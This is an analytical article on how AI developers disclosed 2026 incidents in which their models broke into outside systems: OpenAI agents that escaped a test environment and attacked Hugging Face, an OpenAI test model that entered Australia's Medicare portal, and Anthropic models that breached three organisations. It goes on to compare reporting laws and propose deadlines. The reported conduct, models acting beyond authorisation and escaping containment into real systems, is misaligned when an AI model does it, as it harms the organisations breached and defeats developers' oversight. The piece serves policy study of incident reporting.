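OpenAI did not detect the breach as it happened. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI then began searching its records of billions of runs for other victims. It might not have looked so soon, or at all, if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack.

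Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, which comes to about $15 million a month. A rule that punishes only known incidents would favour a developer that avoided this expense by never searching, like the programme offices that avoided cyber tests.

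#### The 29 days before OpenAI told the agency

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the reason for this delay was that the company had wanted to establish more facts before contacting the organisations affected, according to Information Age. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' behaviour, and a hasty message to the wrong organisation would have wasted the recipient's time.

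But Services Australia had the server's records and could have helped to establish the facts. The vulnerability presumably stayed open until the agency began work on it in mid-September. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", so a less capable attacker might have found the same way in. And after at least 29 days of checking, OpenAI still sent an e-mail that it later had to correct.

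OpenAI may also have been reluctant to announce another breach so soon after the Hugging Face affair. Kwon did not give that as a reason, and the delay alone cannot show whether it was one. He conceded that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates.

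#### The nine days inside the government

The e-mail arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday. Staff found it at 2.12pm on Friday, during what the agency called a daily sweep of the inbox. A sweep at the same hour on Thursday should have caught it, so either nobody checked that day or somebody overlooked it.

Agencies have little reason to watch an inbox for outsiders' tips around the clock, since the tips are often worthless, as the Pentagon found. OpenAI's mistake was to report an actual intrusion there. Services Australia has a security operations centre staffed day and night, and a telephone call to it could have avoided the 36-hour delay. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice "unacceptable".

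However, the inbox explains only a small part of the nine days. Staff began to triage the report on Friday, started validating it after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. About four more days passed before the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The agency had a motive to keep quiet, because it would have to explain its own flaw. But its staff may simply have treated the e-mail as a routine vulnerability report and not realised that an AI company had admitted to an intrusion.

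Government staff then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They may have wanted time to secure the portal and look for damage, or wanted the government to announce the breach first and present itself as the victim. Albanese announced the breach in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly.

### Why report a breach that nobody had noticed

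Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail. In the reporting model, p was low for this breach, so a company that cared only about its expected losses might have said nothing.

However, OpenAI had many breaches to hide. If each of 100 organisations had an independent 3 per cent chance of tracing suspicious activity to the company on its own, the probability that at least one would do so would be 95 per cent (1 − 0.97^100). Investigators would then ask about the other breaches. OpenAI may also have told the agency because it thought it owed the agency a warning. Either way, its conduct is weak evidence of what a developer with only one breach to hide would do.

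### How other breaches came to light in 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. The company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of its agents' probable role to 20 July, about a day before it came forward.

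On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Those evaluations went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Breach | Date of the event | Developer knew | Victim learned from the developer | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
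| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal, by an OpenAI model | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by Albanese |
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April | | | 30 July, by Anthropic |

OpenAI was much quicker to speak publicly about the Hugging Face incident than to contact Services Australia. Hugging Face had already published its account, so OpenAI would have gained little by staying silent, and might have seemed to be hiding something once somebody identified the agents. Services Australia did not know about its breach, so OpenAI was not under the same pressure. Two incidents do not establish a pattern, and the Medicare breach was also harder to find because it was part of a far larger search.

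Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that his company would have notified the government of such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". He may be right, but there is no way to confirm it from the public dates. More than two months passed between Anthropic's earliest evaluations and its announcement, and it is not public when the company noticed or when it told the three victims. Orr also said "we have looked" and that Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, though the value of that assurance depends on how thoroughly it searched.

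### What the companies gained or lost by speaking

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to" and that it should have handled its response better. Albanese then told reporters that the company had been constructive and open with the government, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

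OpenAI still faced a government taskforce, a question about whether it had committed a crime and a hostile parliamentary hearing. Jo Briskey, who chairs the inquiry, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". The breach would have caused trouble for OpenAI however well the company reported it, but Albanese had also complained about the delay and the choice of inbox, so an early telephone call might have spared it some of the anger.

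In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. At the end of that month, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, told Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. OpenAI's candour does not seem to have prompted either investigation. Axios reported that the FTC's had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Hawley was asking about a breach that the victim had already made public.

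Companies still have reason to fear that disclosing a breach will bring them trouble. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. That seems likely, because legislators can summon a company only about a breach they know of. It may also help explain why both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which would expose their rivals too. However, welcoming a rule that has not yet been written commits them to little.

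These cases cannot show whether disclosure benefits developers, because they involve only two companies and the breaches differed in severity and in who the victims were. The table also omits developers that found a breach and stayed silent. Most of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified have attracted much less attention than Medicare, so OpenAI's treatment in Australia may be unusually harsh. The breach also cannot explain all of the public's distrust. In a JWS Research survey in August, before Australians knew of the breach, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

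### Duties to report in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". Both laws and the Illinois act that requires audits define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that the definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

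Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face attack met these conditions. The agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into a real company, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI. It was even harder to show that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach looks even less likely to qualify, because it injured nobody and OpenAI has not suggested that the model deceived it.

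The European Union's AI Act has a separate reporting duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. This duty also depends on harm, but it covers more kinds of harm.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights |
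| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

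If any of these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, Australia would have gained time only if the office that received the report had passed it on. All three laws require the report to go to a government office in the developer's market, but Services Australia needed it most. Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. A state agency with no authority to act on a warning about a foreign government's computers can make little use of it.

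The reports may also lack detail, since the existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. They propose giving officials the power to ask further questions, including how the developer detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it told the people affected. The answer to the last question would have revealed OpenAI's delay.

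These duties mostly do not cover defence systems. California excludes lawful federal activity, and the EU exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry that wants a supplier to report when its model enters a system without permission therefore has to require this in the contract. The contract should cover the supplier's internal test models as well as its products, since the model that entered the Medicare portal was never meant for release.

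### Australia's plans for 2027

The Australian government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of cyber incidents involving AI. It is also considering an AI safety body and criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain violations, according to Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a Vietnamese news report. The report lists problems the government has yet to solve, such as how to define carelessness and how to enforce the law against a foreign company.

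Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* argues that, to prevent such breaches, politicians only need to make the right people liable, so that developers' leaders "risk ruin" if they fail to invest in fixes that would work. Under this approach, politicians do not have to decide between better training and stronger containment. This could encourage prevention, because a developer knows its own systems better than a regulator does.

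But somebody has to discover the breach first. A company that expects any breach to ruin it has a strong reason to hide one that, as Kwon conceded, the victim might never have noticed. Australia could reduce that risk by applying Kaplow and Shavell's idea of lighter sanctions for those who report themselves, and by making concealment a separate and more serious offence. Faster reports should earn larger reductions, because a company that received the same leniency after 29 days as it would have the next morning would have no reason to hurry.

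### Short deadlines and incomplete facts

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". For example, suppose a developer finds signs that its models entered 200 organisations' systems, but half of these are false alarms. If it notifies everyone after three days, the 100 unaffected organisations each waste one employee's day. If it waits 29 days to be certain, the 100 breached organisations each stay exposed for another 26 days, or 2,600 days in total. Early notice is better if a day's exposure harms an organisation more than losing about 18 minutes of one employee's time.

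The calculation is less favourable if most of the warnings are false or if they all go to one small agency. Early notices can also contain serious errors. A developer might say that a model had copied patient records, and frighten millions of people before finding that the files contained only totals. This is a reason to send the first notice privately to the organisation and its national cyber agency, and to tell the public once they have checked the main facts.

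Arnold and Llerena suggest that, where rapid reporting would interfere with efforts to contain an incident, the law could require a simple notice at first and a thorough report later. They would allow more relaxed deadlines for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face attack. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to learn from the incident, but less sense for a victim whose system may still be open to attack. A two-stage rule could treat the two differently:

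| | First notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours after staff have good reason to suspect a breach | 30 days after the first notice, with updates if work continues |
| Recipient | The affected organisation and its national cyber agency | Both of these and the regulator |
| Contents | The system, the time, what the model is known to have reached, what nobody has checked yet, and a person to call | What the model reached, why the developer's controls failed, when staff noticed, who else is affected and what has changed |

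Under such a rule, OpenAI would have contacted Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. It could have said it was still checking for credentials, and the agency could have replaced its passwords as a precaution. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice already report in stages, sending an initial report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

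The second deadline needs its own penalty, because a developer might meet the first by sending a notice too vague to use and then never follow up. Honest mistakes in the first notice should not be penalised, or lawyers will remove everything that might later prove wrong. The 72 hours should start when the company first suspects a breach, because a company that only has to report what it has "determined" can postpone the determination. Dated security records, like the one OpenAI had made by 12 August, would let an investigator check when the 72 hours began.

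Even a rule requiring notice immediately after discovery would have left up to 54 days before OpenAI knew what its model had done. With notice three days after discovery, Services Australia would still have waited about 57 days instead of 83. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have a reason to do it badly or skip it. They have the same reason to search old records badly or not at all if the duty to report depends on what they find. To shorten the first 54 days, a law would have to require developers to monitor their models' internet activity during training and review the records within a fixed time.
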